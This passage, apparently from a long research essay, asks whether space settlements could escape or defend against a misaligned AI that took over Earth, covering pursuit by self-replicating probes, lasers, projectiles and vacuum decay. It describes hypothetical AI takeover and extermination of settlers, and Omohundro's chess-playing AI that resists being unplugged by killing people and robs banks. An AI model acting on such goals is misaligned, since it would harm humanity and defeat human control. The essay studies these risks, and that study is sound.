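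To power the launches, they propose dismantling Mercury and turning half of it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Each new batch of collectors would supply the energy to mine material for the next, with five years between mining the material and using it. Because growth is exponential, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The table shows what the swarm could then launch, assuming 30-gram replicators and allowing for losses in the collectors and coilguns.

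| How the probe brakes | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time the swarm needs to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| No rocket (the expansion of space slows it) | 0.99*c* | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

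The paper's title comes from the fusion case. With 500-tonne replicators, the times rise to between 754 and 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the voyages.

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design, which is very sensitive to both. They allow 40 probes per galaxy at 0.99*c* because dust would destroy most of them on the longest routes. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, their formula would give more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy on those routes, and they accept that leaving our own group of galaxies would become problematic. If the fission rocket turned half as much of its fuel into energy, the 30-gram replicator would need about 9,500 tonnes at launch to stop from 0.5*c*, instead of about 31.

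These weaknesses matter much less for an AI trying to reach only the nearer stars. At 0.1*c* the same fission rocket would weigh under 400 grams at launch, or about a kilogram if it were half as efficient. A one-gigawatt power station could launch it with four days' output, so the AI would not need to dismantle Mercury first. Once the swarm was in place, launching one such probe to every star in the galaxy would use less energy than the sun emits in a second. Many probes might be lost because there is far more dust within a galaxy than between galaxies, but a slow probe can survive hitting much larger grains.

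A heavy replicator would give the settlers a longer head start. A 500-tonne machine with a fission rocket for braking from 0.1*c* would weigh over 6,000 tonnes at launch. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that humanity now controls 12 trillion watts of power. One launch would use all of it for about 15 years, so an AI would have to expand its energy supply before it could send many of these machines. That would delay it by decades if the plan for Mercury is roughly right, and by longer if the exponential growth hit a bottleneck that Armstrong and Sandberg did not foresee.

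### Catching a ship in flight

Suppose settlers leave at speed *u* and a pursuer leaves *h* years later at a higher speed *v*. After the pursuer has flown for *t* years, the settlers have covered *u*(*h* + *t*) and the pursuer *vt*. Setting these equal gives

*t* = *uh*/(*v* − *u*), at a distance of *uvh*/(*v* − *u*)

If settlers leave Earth at 0.1*c* and a pursuer follows 100 years later at 0.5*c*, the settlers start with a lead of ten light-years. The pursuer gains 0.4 light-years on them each year, so it reaches them 25 years after its launch, 12.5 light-years from Earth. These times are measured by clocks on Earth.

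| Settlers' speed | Pursuer's speed | Head start | Flight time of the pursuer | Distance from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 0.5*c* | 100 years | 25 years | 12.5 light-years |
| 0.1*c* | 0.99*c* | 100 years | 11 years | 11 light-years |
| 0.1*c* | 0.5*c* | 1,000 years | 250 years | 125 light-years |
| 0.4*c* | 0.5*c* | 100 years | 400 years | 200 light-years |
| 0.49*c* | 0.5*c* | 100 years | 4,900 years | 2,450 light-years |

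The distance settlers can travel before being caught grows only in proportion to their head start, so a lead ten times as long takes them ten times as far. Extra speed helps them much more, especially as they approach the pursuer's speed. If they match it, the pursuer never catches them while they keep moving. A pursuer already five times as fast as the settlers gains little from going faster, because their existing lead makes up most of the distance it has to cover.

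Settlers would struggle to outrun an AI's probes, because ships that carry people are much heavier. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a ship with human couples, life support and a factory to weigh thousands of tonnes, about a hundred million times the mass of their replicator. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, suggests instead sending the information needed to rebuild human bodies or minds at the destination. Settlers sent this way might travel as light as the probes behind them, but rebuilding them would take very advanced machines, presumably including AI.

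Most settlers would stop somewhere, and for them the travel time is more informative than the formula. Settlers bound for Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years away, would arrive after 42 years at 0.1*c*. If an AI took over Earth 100 years after they left and launched a probe at 0.5*c*, the probe would arrive about 8 years later, when the colony had had about 66 years to grow. If someone on Earth managed to send a warning at launch, it would arrive 4.2 years before the probe, but only about two weeks before a probe travelling at 0.99*c*. Whether a colony could use this time to prepare a defence depends on the offence-defence balance.

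Distance would give settlements inside the solar system little protection. Even today's rockets could reach them within about a decade, and machines travelling at 0.01*c*, a tenth of the speed in the slow design above, would reach Pluto in two and a half to four and a half weeks. A town founded a century before the machines launched might have used the time to dig shelters, but it would still be only a few light-minutes or light-hours from Earth.

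### Whether settlers could hide

To send machines to a settlement, an AI would need to know where it is. An AI that took over Earth would probably inherit the flight plans of every settlement that people had founded openly, so the groups that could hide would mostly be those that left in secret or changed course after everyone had stopped watching. Even a one-degree turn, followed by ten light-years of flight, would put a ship about 280 times as far from its expected position as Pluto is from the sun. However, the engine burn needed to turn might be visible from a long way off.

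The number of possible hiding places grows quickly with the settlers' head start. After 100 years at 0.1*c*, the settlers could be anywhere within ten light-years, a sphere containing only about ten star systems. After 1,000 years, the sphere has a thousand times the volume and contains more than ten thousand stars. This would be an excellent defence against a fixed number of search ships, but it is much weaker against self-replicating probes, which need only ten more doublings to match a thousand times as many targets. The search still takes longer because the probes have to fly to the edge of the larger sphere.

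Settlers could avoid stars and live on comets. The economist Robin Hanson considered this while imagining a future in which our descendants fill the solar system, cannot yet leave it, and prey on one another. He thought predators could map and track even the roughly hundred billion comets that orbit far from the sun. His worry looks reasonable, because one 30-gram replicator for each comet would add up to only three million tonnes, about the mass of a rocky asteroid 140 metres across.

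The AI might not need to visit every comet to find the inhabited ones, because settlements give off heat. Suppose 10,000 settlers live inside a comet ten kilometres wide, 10,000 times as far from the sun as Earth is, and use ten kilowatts each, or 100 megawatts in total. Sunlight warms such a comet with about one kilowatt, so the settlement would release roughly a hundred thousand times as much heat as the comet receives from the sun. Insulation would not hide the settlement for long, because the heat would eventually have to escape to keep the settlers from overheating.

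Today's telescopes could not detect 100 megawatts of heat at that distance from Earth, and settlers could make the heat harder to see. They might spread it over a large, cold surface, but a surface at a tenth of the temperature needs 10,000 times the area to shed the same power. A radiator that covers about a fifth of a square kilometre at room temperature would need to cover 2,200 square kilometres at 30 degrees above absolute zero. Settlers could instead point the radiator away from the sun, which would work until some of the searchers were farther from the sun than they were. Hiding is therefore easier for small groups that use little power, but such groups may struggle to stay self-sufficient.

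Armstrong and Sandberg think fleeing is more likely to work than hiding. A group might leave so fast that nobody could catch it by the time they worked out its direction, or so many ships might leave at once that some would get through. But they add that a dominant power could prevent this by stationing unobtrusive "police probes" in most of the universe beforehand, even if it had no other use for the territory. An AI with a few centuries before the first starship left could do the same around every nearby star, so its probes would be there before the settlers arrived.

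### Where the chase has to end

The event horizon limits pursuit, though it is very far away. According to the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of space is speeding up, so the distances ahead of a beam of light keep growing as it travels. Nothing that starts here today, not even light or vacuum collapse, could ever get past the horizon. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where the galaxies are now. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside it, and roughly three of them become unreachable every year.

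The claim that a misaligned AI could destroy a civilisation of any size is therefore false as it stands. If people already lived on both sides of the event horizon around the place where the AI arose, it could not reach all of them. Those beyond the horizon would still be vulnerable to an AI built nearby, because each galaxy has its own horizon.

A civilisation like that would first have to spread from one planet, and the harder question is whether its settlers could get beyond reach before something came after them. Olson treats the distance to the horizon as a budget, which every journey uses up at the rate at which light could have travelled. If *R* is the budget, a ship that keeps up a constant speed *u* forever ends up at a distance of *uR*, with *u* as a fraction of the speed of light. A pursuer that leaves *h* years later at speed *v* can get no further than *v*(*R* − *h*). It follows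 that the settlers escape for good only if

*h* > *R*(1 − *u*/*v*)

With *R* at 16.5 billion years, settlers at 0.5*c* would need a head start of about 8 billion years over a probe at 0.99*c*. At 0.98*c* they would need 167 million. With a head start of only a century, their speed would have to be within about six parts in a billion of the pursuer's. (For waits of billions of years the formula slightly flatters the settlers, because the budget runs down more slowly than the calendar as space expands, so they would need even more ordinary years.)

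If those fleeing match the pursuer's speed and both travel at almost the speed of light, they can settle safely only in galaxies that move beyond the pursuer's reach during their head start. Ord estimates that three galaxies a year become unreachable, so a century's lead would give them about 300 out of 20 billion. On his figures for the expansion of the universe, the trip to any of these would take more than 300 billion years, over twenty times the universe's present age. Escape is therefore physically possible, but no plan for settling space could sensibly rely on it.

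A civilisation that had expanded undisturbed for billions of years would be much safer. Olson calculates that if it spreads at about 0.26*c*, settlements in half of the volume it finally fills will be unable to signal home from the moment they are founded. At 0.5*c* the share is 70%, and close to the speed of light it approaches seven-eighths. The same distances would stop signals from home reaching those settlements, so an AI that arose on Earth after they were founded could never affect them. At 0.5*c*, founding the nearest of them would take well over ten billion years.

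Fast ships can delay contact between settlements, but only the expansion of space can end it. Some people expect isolation much sooner because they add speeds incorrectly. If two ships leave Earth in opposite directions at 0.7*c* each, the gap between them grows by 1.4 light-years a year as measured from Earth, but their speed relative to each other is (0.7 + 0.7)/(1 + 0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.94*c*, so a signal can still cross the gap. A message that one ship sends a year after departure, by Earth's clocks, gains on the other by 0.3 light-years a year and arrives 4.7 years later.

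The expansion of the universe will never separate settlements within the Milky Way, because gravity holds the galaxy together. Gravity also holds together the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that include ours. In about 150 billion years every such group will lose contact with the rest, and Ord notes that a disaster in one could then no longer spread to the others. This assumes that the standard model is right about how the expansion is accelerating. Ord warns that this is not settled science, and that if dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, behaves differently enough from what the model assumes, there may be no horizon and no galaxy safely out of reach.

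### What the empty sky tells us

If misaligned AIs often arose elsewhere and sent out machines like these, some of them should have arrived here by now, or at least have changed distant galaxies in ways astronomers could see. Armstrong and Sandberg count the galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. They find about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago and travelled at 0.5*c*, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago and travelled at 0.99*c*.

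If each of the 2.6 million galaxies had a one-in-a-million chance of producing such an AI in time, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one had sent probes our way. Nobody has found any, but this does not show that the true chance is lower. A world that hostile probes had overrun long ago would have no astronomers to report it, so observers would exist only where the probes had not come, however common they were elsewhere.

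Looking for distant expansion avoids part of this problem, but a fast attacker would give little warning. Ord explains that if a civilisation expanded towards us at 0.5*c*, it would already be halfway to Earth when we could first see it. The closer its speed to that of light, the less time we would have between first seeing it and its arrival. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, finds conditions in which no civilisation is visible beyond the Milky Way even though ambitious life already fills a substantial part of the universe. An expanding AI could also hide deliberately. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

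Robin Hanson and three colleagues included these effects in their "grabby aliens" model (2021), in which some civilisations expand quickly, change whatever they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The forum post *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox* explains the argument from timing. In this argument, advanced life appears extremely rarely at first and then much more often, and the universe has at least as much habitable time ahead of it as behind it. Unless early civilisations fill space and stop later ones from appearing, humanity would then be among the first 1% of civilisations of its kind. On this reading, expanding civilisations exist, but none had reached us before we appeared, and they move too fast for us to have much chance of seeing them coming.

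In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue instead that the puzzle comes from multiplying single best guesses for quantities that are uncertain by many factors of ten, such as how often life begins. For example, if a thousand civilisations per galaxy and one per billion galaxies were equally likely, the average would be about 500 per galaxy. That average would make the silence look astonishing, yet there would be a 50% chance that we are alone in our galaxy. If we are, there may be nobody within reach who could have built a dangerous AI.

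In the grabby model, something already crosses between galaxies, which would be strong evidence that machines can do it, but if humanity is alone, the sky offers no evidence either way. Astronomers can at most limit the product of three numbers: how many technological civilisations arise, what fraction of them lose control to an AI, and what fraction of those AIs expand where we could see them. If the first number is close to zero, the sky would look just as empty whether every misaligned AI pursued its makers across the galaxy or none did.

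## Whether settlements could defend themselves across large distances

An AI that got its machines to a settlement would still have to defeat the people there. How hard that would be depends partly on the offence-defence balance. This can be written as a ratio *k*, where a defender who spends *D* can hold out against any attacker who spends less than *kD*. People who call space warfare "defence-dominant" usually mean that *k* is greater than one, but a settlement could still lose to an attacker rich enough to spend more than *k* times as much.

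Humanity now uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 trillion watts, well above Ord's figure of 12 trillion. Suppose an AI on Earth has taken control of all that power, while a city of a million people on Mars runs on ten gigawatts. The AI has 2,000 times as much power as the city, so if both sides put everything into the war, the city would fall even if *k* were 1,000. But a settlement with the whole output of one star could hold off an AI with the whole output of another, even if *k* were only 2.

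The ratio also assumes that both sides can build roughly the same things. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* notes that the concept is less relevant to a war between humanity and a misaligned superhuman AI, because the AI would probably have a large technological advantage. Much of the dispute about defending settlements arises because some people picture a few thousand settlers in domes, while others picture a civilisation with its own superintelligence and the energy of a star.

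### Settlers far behind the attacker

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall expects distance to favour the settlers, unless they have gone back to pre-modern conditions. He notes that scholars of international relations disagree about whether anyone can measure the balance between offence and defence, but that most of those who find the idea useful think it tends to favour defence.

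That exception should probably be much wider. Those scholars mostly study wars between human states, whose weapons differed far less than those of a superintelligence and a young colony would. A Mars city with today's technology might detect a probe six months before it arrived and still be unable to stop it.

Short distances in space may favour attack even between human powers. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman argues that better weapons, orbital transport and object tracking already give attackers the advantage near Earth, though he thinks the US Space Force could offset it by concentrating on defensive technology. Satellites follow predictable paths a fraction of a light-second from the ground. A town on the Moon would have an equally predictable position, only slightly more than one light-second away.

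Rendall quotes *Dark Skies* (2020), in which the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues against space expansion and extends the warning to the whole solar system. Deudney compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". The settlements would be as scattered as Pacific islands, but the weapons would be enormous relative to the places where people lived. He adds that giant lasers might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles now cross the Earth. Rendall replies that a bomb is no danger to an island if nobody can deliver it, and is less dangerous if delivery takes so long that the islanders can prepare.

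Deudney's argument is stronger than Rendall's for Mars, because light from Earth gets there within minutes. He concedes that the outer solar system and beyond are too far away for such quick strikes. Rendall's reply therefore works best for settlements around other stars, provided that the people there can make use of the time that distance gives them.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a philosophy blog, describes an earlier case against colonising space by the philosopher Phil Torres. Torres rejects Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome for civilisation. He would instead choose the option with the least bad worst case, which he thinks rules out colonising space. Under his rule, a small chance of a terrible war could be enough to reject colonisation. Anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability also needs to know how likely the attacker is to win.

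### Offence at the limit of technology

Jordan Stone, then a doctoral student, argued in 2025 that even a superintelligent defender would eventually lose. He accepted that war has typically favoured defence, but thought the power to destroy has always exceeded the power to build or protect. His example was that countries took thousands of years to create, while nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He expected this gap to widen until, at the limit of technology, some attack would defeat every defence. He thought a superintelligence built purely for destruction would then beat one protecting people, especially if the attacker did not care about surviving. He also could not imagine any defence against a self-replicating probe that could study a settlement's defences and redesign itself to defeat them.

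Stone said most people he had talked to about this disagreed with him. He had made a similar argument in a comment under *Space settlement and the time of perils*, adding that lasers would give an advantage to whoever fired first, because nobody could see them coming.

The redesigning probe has less of an advantage than it seems to, because a defending superintelligence could redesign its defences too. At the limit of technology, both sides would already have the best machines that physics allows. The outcome would then depend on the resources needed to build each weapon and to stop it.

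In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge asks how much people in one galaxy should worry about rogue AIs in others. He warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong on specific points. Wiblin, drawing on Millidge, concludes that known physics strongly favours defence in a war between galaxies, so mature civilisations would probably keep whatever galaxies they colonised first. Both are considering opponents that each have a whole galaxy's resources and are millions of light-years apart. Settlers would face the same kinds of weapon (beams of light, very fast projectiles, and machines that slow down and land) at much shorter range.

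### Beams of light

A laser gives no warning, because the first light that reveals the attack is the attack itself. However, every beam spreads as it travels. The radius of the bright central spot is approximately

*r* ≈ 1.22 *λL*/*A*

where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *A* the width of the mirror that sends the beam out. With a wavelength of one micrometre (just beyond visible red) and a ten-metre mirror, the spot has a radius of about 37 metres at one light-second. At the nearest star it has a radius of about 5 million kilometres, or seven times that of the sun.

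A mirror ten times as wide makes the spot ten times narrower and the light in it a hundred times as intense. To shrink the spot to the size of the Earth at the nearest star, an attacker would need a mirror about eight kilometres wide, which would not be a large project for an AI that could dismantle Mercury. Matching the strength of sunlight on Earth across that spot would take about 9,000 times the power humanity now uses, but less than a billionth of the sun's output. If the AI had surrounded the sun with collectors and put all of their power into the beam, the planet would receive about two billion times normal sunlight. In a week, that would deliver as much energy as it takes to pull an Earth-sized planet apart.

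A commenter under *Space settlement and the time of perils* gives several reasons to worry less about lasers. An attacker firing from inside the settlers' system would first have to travel there, which would give the settlers time to notice it. A more distant attacker would need a huge lens, which others might see and attack during its construction. Defenders could shield important targets with comparatively tiny mirrors, or spread out so that no single target was essential. The commenter also cites an estimate that lasers are effective only out to about one light-second against anything that can react.

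Spreading out is the best of these defences. Mirrors might work against a moderately powerful beam, but a mirror that reflected 99.99% of a beam as powerful as two billion suns would still absorb the output of 200,000 suns. To attack the lens, the settlers would have to send something across the same light-years, so they would face the same difficulties as the attacker. The one-light-second limit does not protect a planet, because a planet cannot react.

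### Moving out of the way

An attacker sees its target where it was when the light left, and the beam then takes just as long to get there. If light takes a time *T* to travel between them, the target has 2*T* in which to move somewhere unexpected. At an acceleration *a*, it can move

½*a*(2*T*)² = 2*aT*²

Suppose a space habitat can accelerate at 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of Earth's gravity, and changes direction at random. The table compares the distance the habitat could move to the width of the beam.

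| Distance | Beam radius, 10-metre mirror | Beam radius, 1-kilometre mirror | How far the habitat can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-second | 37 m | 37 cm | 2 cm |
| 1 light-minute | 2.2 km | 22 m | 72 m |
| 1 light-hour | 130 km | 1.3 km | 260 km |
| Nearest star | 5 million km | 49,000 km | 360 billion km, with unlimited fuel |

The beam's radius grows in proportion to the distance it travels, but how far the habitat can move to dodge it grows with the square of that distance. From about 30 light-minutes away, the habitat can move farther than the radius of a beam from a ten-metre mirror. Even if the beam is narrower, a habitat ten kilometres wide must move five kilometres to escape a beam aimed at its centre. At this acceleration it can do that only beyond about eight light-minutes, so a habitat near Mars would sometimes be too close to Earth to dodge.

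Fuel is another difficulty inside the solar system. Accelerating constantly at 0.01 metres per second squared for a year uses as much fuel as reaching 315 kilometres a second, nearly twenty times the speed of Voyager 1. No existing rocket could do this, and an early settlement could not do it year after year.

At the distance of the nearest star, by contrast, dodging is easy. The two-way delay is about eight and a half years, and the habitat could shift by 5 million kilometres in that time by gradually changing its speed by a total of under 40 metres a second. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, gives the extreme example of an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy, who would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago and fire a beam that took another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still hit stars, whose paths are predictable, but a habitat that had changed course even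 slightly could be anywhere in an enormous volume.

An AI with enough power could instead flood the whole region where the habitat might be with light. If it spread the sun's entire output over a circle 5 million kilometres in radius, everything inside would receive about 3,700 times the sunlight that Earth gets. To survive, the habitat would have to make its position much less certain. If it could be anywhere in a circle as wide as Earth's orbit, the light would be only about four times as intense as sunlight at Earth, which shielding might handle. Creating that much uncertainty would require a total change of speed of about 1.1 kilometres a second over the eight and a half years, ignoring the gravity of any nearby star.

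A civilisation of moving habitats in deep space would be a much harder target than one on planets. But a habitat far from any star would need its own source of energy, and the first settlements SpaceX has in mind are cities on the Moon and Mars.

### Projectiles and debris

A one-kilogram projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT, over half the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It could flatten a Mars city, and launching it would take less energy than humanity now uses in two hours. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs released perhaps 100 million megatons. Matching that would take about 3,600 tonnes at the same speed. An AI that controlled a star's output could easily launch that much, but it would be far beyond an AI with only today's power stations.

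Unlike a beam, a projectile can carry sensors and engines and correct its course as it approaches, which makes dodging harder. However, it arrives after the light from its launch. Defenders who see the launch have a warning time of

*T*(*c*/*v* − 1)

before it hits. From the nearest star, that is 172 days at 0.9*c* and 16 days at 0.99*c*. Between Earth and Mars at 0.9*c* it is between 20 seconds and two and a half minutes. The warning disappears if the launch is too faint to notice or happens somewhere the defenders are not watching.

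Defenders could leave debris in the projectile's path, since its speed would make any collision more destructive. A stationary gram of gravel would hit something travelling at 0.9*c* with the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT, and a milligram with that of 28 tons. If one milligram grain for every ten square centimetres were enough, a screen covering a habitat ten kilometres wide would weigh about 80 tonnes. A screen as wide as the Earth would weigh about 130 million tonnes, roughly the mass of an asteroid 500 metres across.

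These figures are for a screen facing one direction, and an attacker could go around it or send a first wave to clear a path. The screen would also have to be far in front of the settlement, because the projectile's remains would keep moving at nearly the same speed and need room to spread out. A settlement with plenty of industry could build several layers and replace what it lost, but a new colony would struggle to put even one in place, or to know where to put it.

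### Machines that slow down and land

An attacker that wants to capture a settlement's territory rather than just destroy what is there has to slow down on arrival. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's argument that this makes invasion much less efficient than bombardment, because the ships must carry fuel for braking.

A slower probe needs less fuel but gives the defenders longer to prepare. A probe travelling at 0.1*c* to the nearest star would arrive about 38 years after the light from its launch. A small probe could still escape notice. At that speed, the 30-gram probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's design would have kinetic energy equivalent to about three kilotons of TNT. If it braked over a year, its rocket would give off less than a megawatt, which would be very hard to see unless it passed nearby.

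Such a probe could first land on an unwatched comet, copy itself for decades, and then attack the settlement with an army built from local material. Only the 30-gram probe would have to travel between stars, so the difficulty of sending a large force that far would no longer protect the settlement. To prevent this, settlers would have to watch an entire planetary system or occupy it with machines of their own. When Stone returned to the subject in February 2026, he similarly wrote that self-replicating spacecraft might be easy to defend against unless somebody released them into uninhabited space, where they could grow in power.

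He had also changed his mind about the balance between offence and defence. In 2025 he expected conflicts between star systems to favour offence, but he now thought fundamental physics could settle the question in favour of defence. He suggested debris fields around star systems as one protection. He added that the balance is a ratio whose size matters but is hard to estimate. For a settlement facing an AI that controls a hundred stars, *k* = 2 and *k* = 200 could mean opposite outcomes.

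### Settlers with a superintelligence of their own

A settlement with its own superintelligence could make much better use of the time that distance provides. The colony at Proxima Centauri in the earlier example had 66 years before the pursuing probe arrived, about twice as long as Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury would take. If the settlers' AI could do something similar, the colony would have the energy of a small star by the time the attack came. The attacker might have had longer to prepare, but it could not get more energy from its own star than the star gives off, so a late starter could partly catch up. Proxima gives off less than a five-hundredth as much energy as the sun, so settlers there would still be much weaker than an AI that controlled the sun, but settlers at a star like the sun could match it.

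A settlement could defend itself with a superintelligence only if that system actually protected the settlers. They would have to solve the alignment problem, which people on Earth had failed to solve, or bring a safe system with them. Rendall suggests that some settlements would use their own superintelligences to keep out hostile communications, so this defence would help against signals too. But a settlement that has to build a superintelligence to be safe from another one takes on much of the risk it was supposed to escape.

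An advantage for defenders could also work against humanity. If Wiblin is right that civilisations would keep whatever they colonised first, a misaligned AI would keep the stars it reached before people did. A few well-defended human settlements might hold out indefinitely, but they could not take back the rest of the galaxy, and most of humanity's potential would be lost. Strong defences would be much better for humanity if people already lived around thousands of stars.

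All of this assumes weapons based on known physics. Some who think offence would win expect later discoveries to shift the advantage to the attacker. For example, a stable wormhole into a defended system would let an attacker bring in supplies without crossing the space between, though nobody knows whether such a wormhole is possible.

### Vacuum decay

Stone's main example of a weapon with no defence was vacuum decay. If he is right, neither the settlers' own superintelligence nor a favourable value of *k* would save them.

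Physicists use "vacuum" to mean the state of the fields that fill space when no particles are present. The fields may be in the lowest-energy state there is, in which case the vacuum is stable. Or they may be in a state that is stable against small disturbances even though a lower one exists, which physicists call metastable. *Destroying the universe*, a forum essay, compares a metastable vacuum to an opened fizzy drink. The gas would have less energy outside the liquid, but a small bubble costs more energy to surround with a surface than it releases. For a bubble of radius *R*, the energy needed is

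*E* = 4π*R*²*σ* − (4/3)π*R*³*ε*

where *σ* is the energy cost of each unit of surface and *ε* is the energy released by each unit of volume. A bubble smaller than 2*σ*/*ε* shrinks and disappears. A larger one keeps growing, and would destroy whoever made it along with everyone else in its path.

Vacuum decay could also happen by chance. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) describes a calculation in which chance decay comes 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, though still in the extremely distant future. The concern for settlements is that someone might cause it. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* records that physicists have long discussed whether advanced civilisations might do so by accident through high-energy experiments, and that officials commissioned a study of such dangers for a new collider at Brookhaven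 in the United States.

### What physicists think

The forum debate relies on a survey that Stone himself led, reported in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025). The team identified 105 researchers with relevant expertise and received 20 replies. They asked how likely it is that our vacuum is only metastable, meaning it could in principle decay. The average answer was 45.6%, but the experts disagreed widely. Seven gave between 70% and 95%, mostly because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts a metastable vacuum. Another seven gave 10% or less, many because they doubted that the theory still holds at the high energies involved. The remaining six said 50%, often to express that nobody can know.

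Stone and colleagues then asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay, assuming the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 said 0%, and five gave between 90% and 100%. The reported average of 18.8% cannot be right if the individual answers are as described. Five answers of at least 90%, one of 50% and one of 10% would average at least 25.5% across 20 people, even if everyone else said zero.

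Neither average is very informative, because the answers fall into opposing groups. The sample is also small, and some physicists declined to take part because they feared the media would use the results to attack present-day colliders. Stone and colleagues speculate that the same fear may have led some respondents to give lower figures.

The probability that vacuum decay is possible is easily confused with the probability that someone could trigger it. In 2025 Stone listed vacuum decay as 50% likely to be possible, citing the survey, and a critic pointed out that the figure for triggering it was much lower. Stone answered that arbitrarily advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. The critic gave a good counterexample, a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. People can calculate how it would behave, but nobody could build it because the observable universe contains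 only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

### How anyone might trigger it

The most studied route is through the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023), Strumia finds that triggering the decay would require bringing together about a thousand Higgs bosons, the particles of that field. *Destroying the universe* calculates that this would take less than a kilojoule, about what a kettle uses in half a second. But the bosons would have to converge from all sides as a single coordinated wave. Ordinary collisions produce separate particles and a lot of debris, which would probably spoil the wave. The essay finds no reliable way to avoid this, even with futuristic technology.

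Four of the experts who answered 0% in the survey argued that anything able to trigger decay would already have done so, either in the hot early universe or in a natural collision since. Strumia's work weakens the argument about collisions. He finds that high-energy cosmic rays have probably collided a few at a time, but that collisions of many particles at once have never occurred. An attacker would need to produce a collision of many particles, so past collisions don't show that an attack would fail.

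Tiny black holes might also set off decay, though physicists disagree about this. Making one by colliding two particles would require energies far beyond those of any existing machine. *Destroying the universe* estimates that a straight accelerator using present methods would have to be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* says stronger accelerating fields would reduce the machine to the size of the Oort cloud, the vast shell of comets around the sun. The article argues that the possibility should concern every civilisation in the universe.

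*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that our vacuum is metastable at about 90%, and the chance that a civilisation with a galaxy's resources could deliberately trigger its decay at about 25%. More than half of that 25% comes from theories of quantum gravity, where the estimate is little more than a guess. The essay gives a very low chance that anyone could trigger decay with the resources of a single solar system, so an AI that had just taken over Earth would probably not have this weapon, and might not have it for a very long time.

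If the AI did get the weapon, distance would help almost nobody. A bubble would arrive with practically no warning, and settlers could escape it only if they were already travelling outwards at almost the speed of light. Even with a million years' head start, they would have to maintain about 0.99994*c* until the expansion of space carried them beyond its reach.

### Whether someone could prevent the attempt

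Defence dominance in Wiblin's sense could hold even if decay could be triggered. A civilisation might be able to defend its galaxies with few resources against anyone who wanted to take them, yet be helpless against someone willing to destroy everything. Defence dominance in this sense would therefore not guarantee a settlement's survival.

One reply is that an established superintelligence would stop such attempts within its own territory. An accelerator the size of a planetary system would take a long time to build and be hard to hide from whoever already controlled the system. Forethought, a research organisation, explains that time and distance make it very difficult to maintain a central government across the cosmos. The title of its article, *A Nightwatchman on Every Probe*, suggests a local alternative in which each expedition carries its own enforcer, which could act without waiting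 years for instructions.

This could protect a well-run human civilisation from its own settlements, though it would have to succeed everywhere, and the task would grow with the number of places to watch. It would not help against a misaligned AI that already held power in its region, because the AI would control both the accelerators and the enforcers. The settlers' guardians could act against it only if they entered its territory before it finished building the accelerators.

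An AI that wanted to use the stars for almost any purpose would lose them if it triggered vacuum decay, so it might gain more by threatening to trigger it than by doing so. Settlers could in principle make the same threat against an AI. But small, poor settlements would need such a deterrent most and be least able to build it.

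## Whether it would have a reason to pursue every settlement

An AI able to destroy every settlement would also need a reason to do so, and misaligned AIs could have very different goals. A hostile AI would aim to kill humans. An indifferent AI would seek resources for some other purpose and give no weight to whether people live or die. A homebound AI would have goals so narrow or short-lived that it never left Earth, though it might kill everyone there.

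A hostile AI would keep searching for settlers after it had everything else it wanted, so they could survive only by defeating or escaping it. A forum writer called titotal proposed the word "extinctionist" for such an AI in the discussion of *Space settlement and the time of perils*. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which their writer calls low-effort and very speculative, estimated that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 4% chance that an active wish to kill people leads them to cause human extinction. Such a wish could come from training, in which humans are prominent, or from a deal to carry out somebody else's threat.

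An AI that stayed on its home world would leave a self-sufficient settlement elsewhere alone. Whether an AI is likely to stay there depends on what almost any goal would require it to do.

### Why most goals favour expansion

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and to kill them if they keep trying, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break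 into computers and rob banks.

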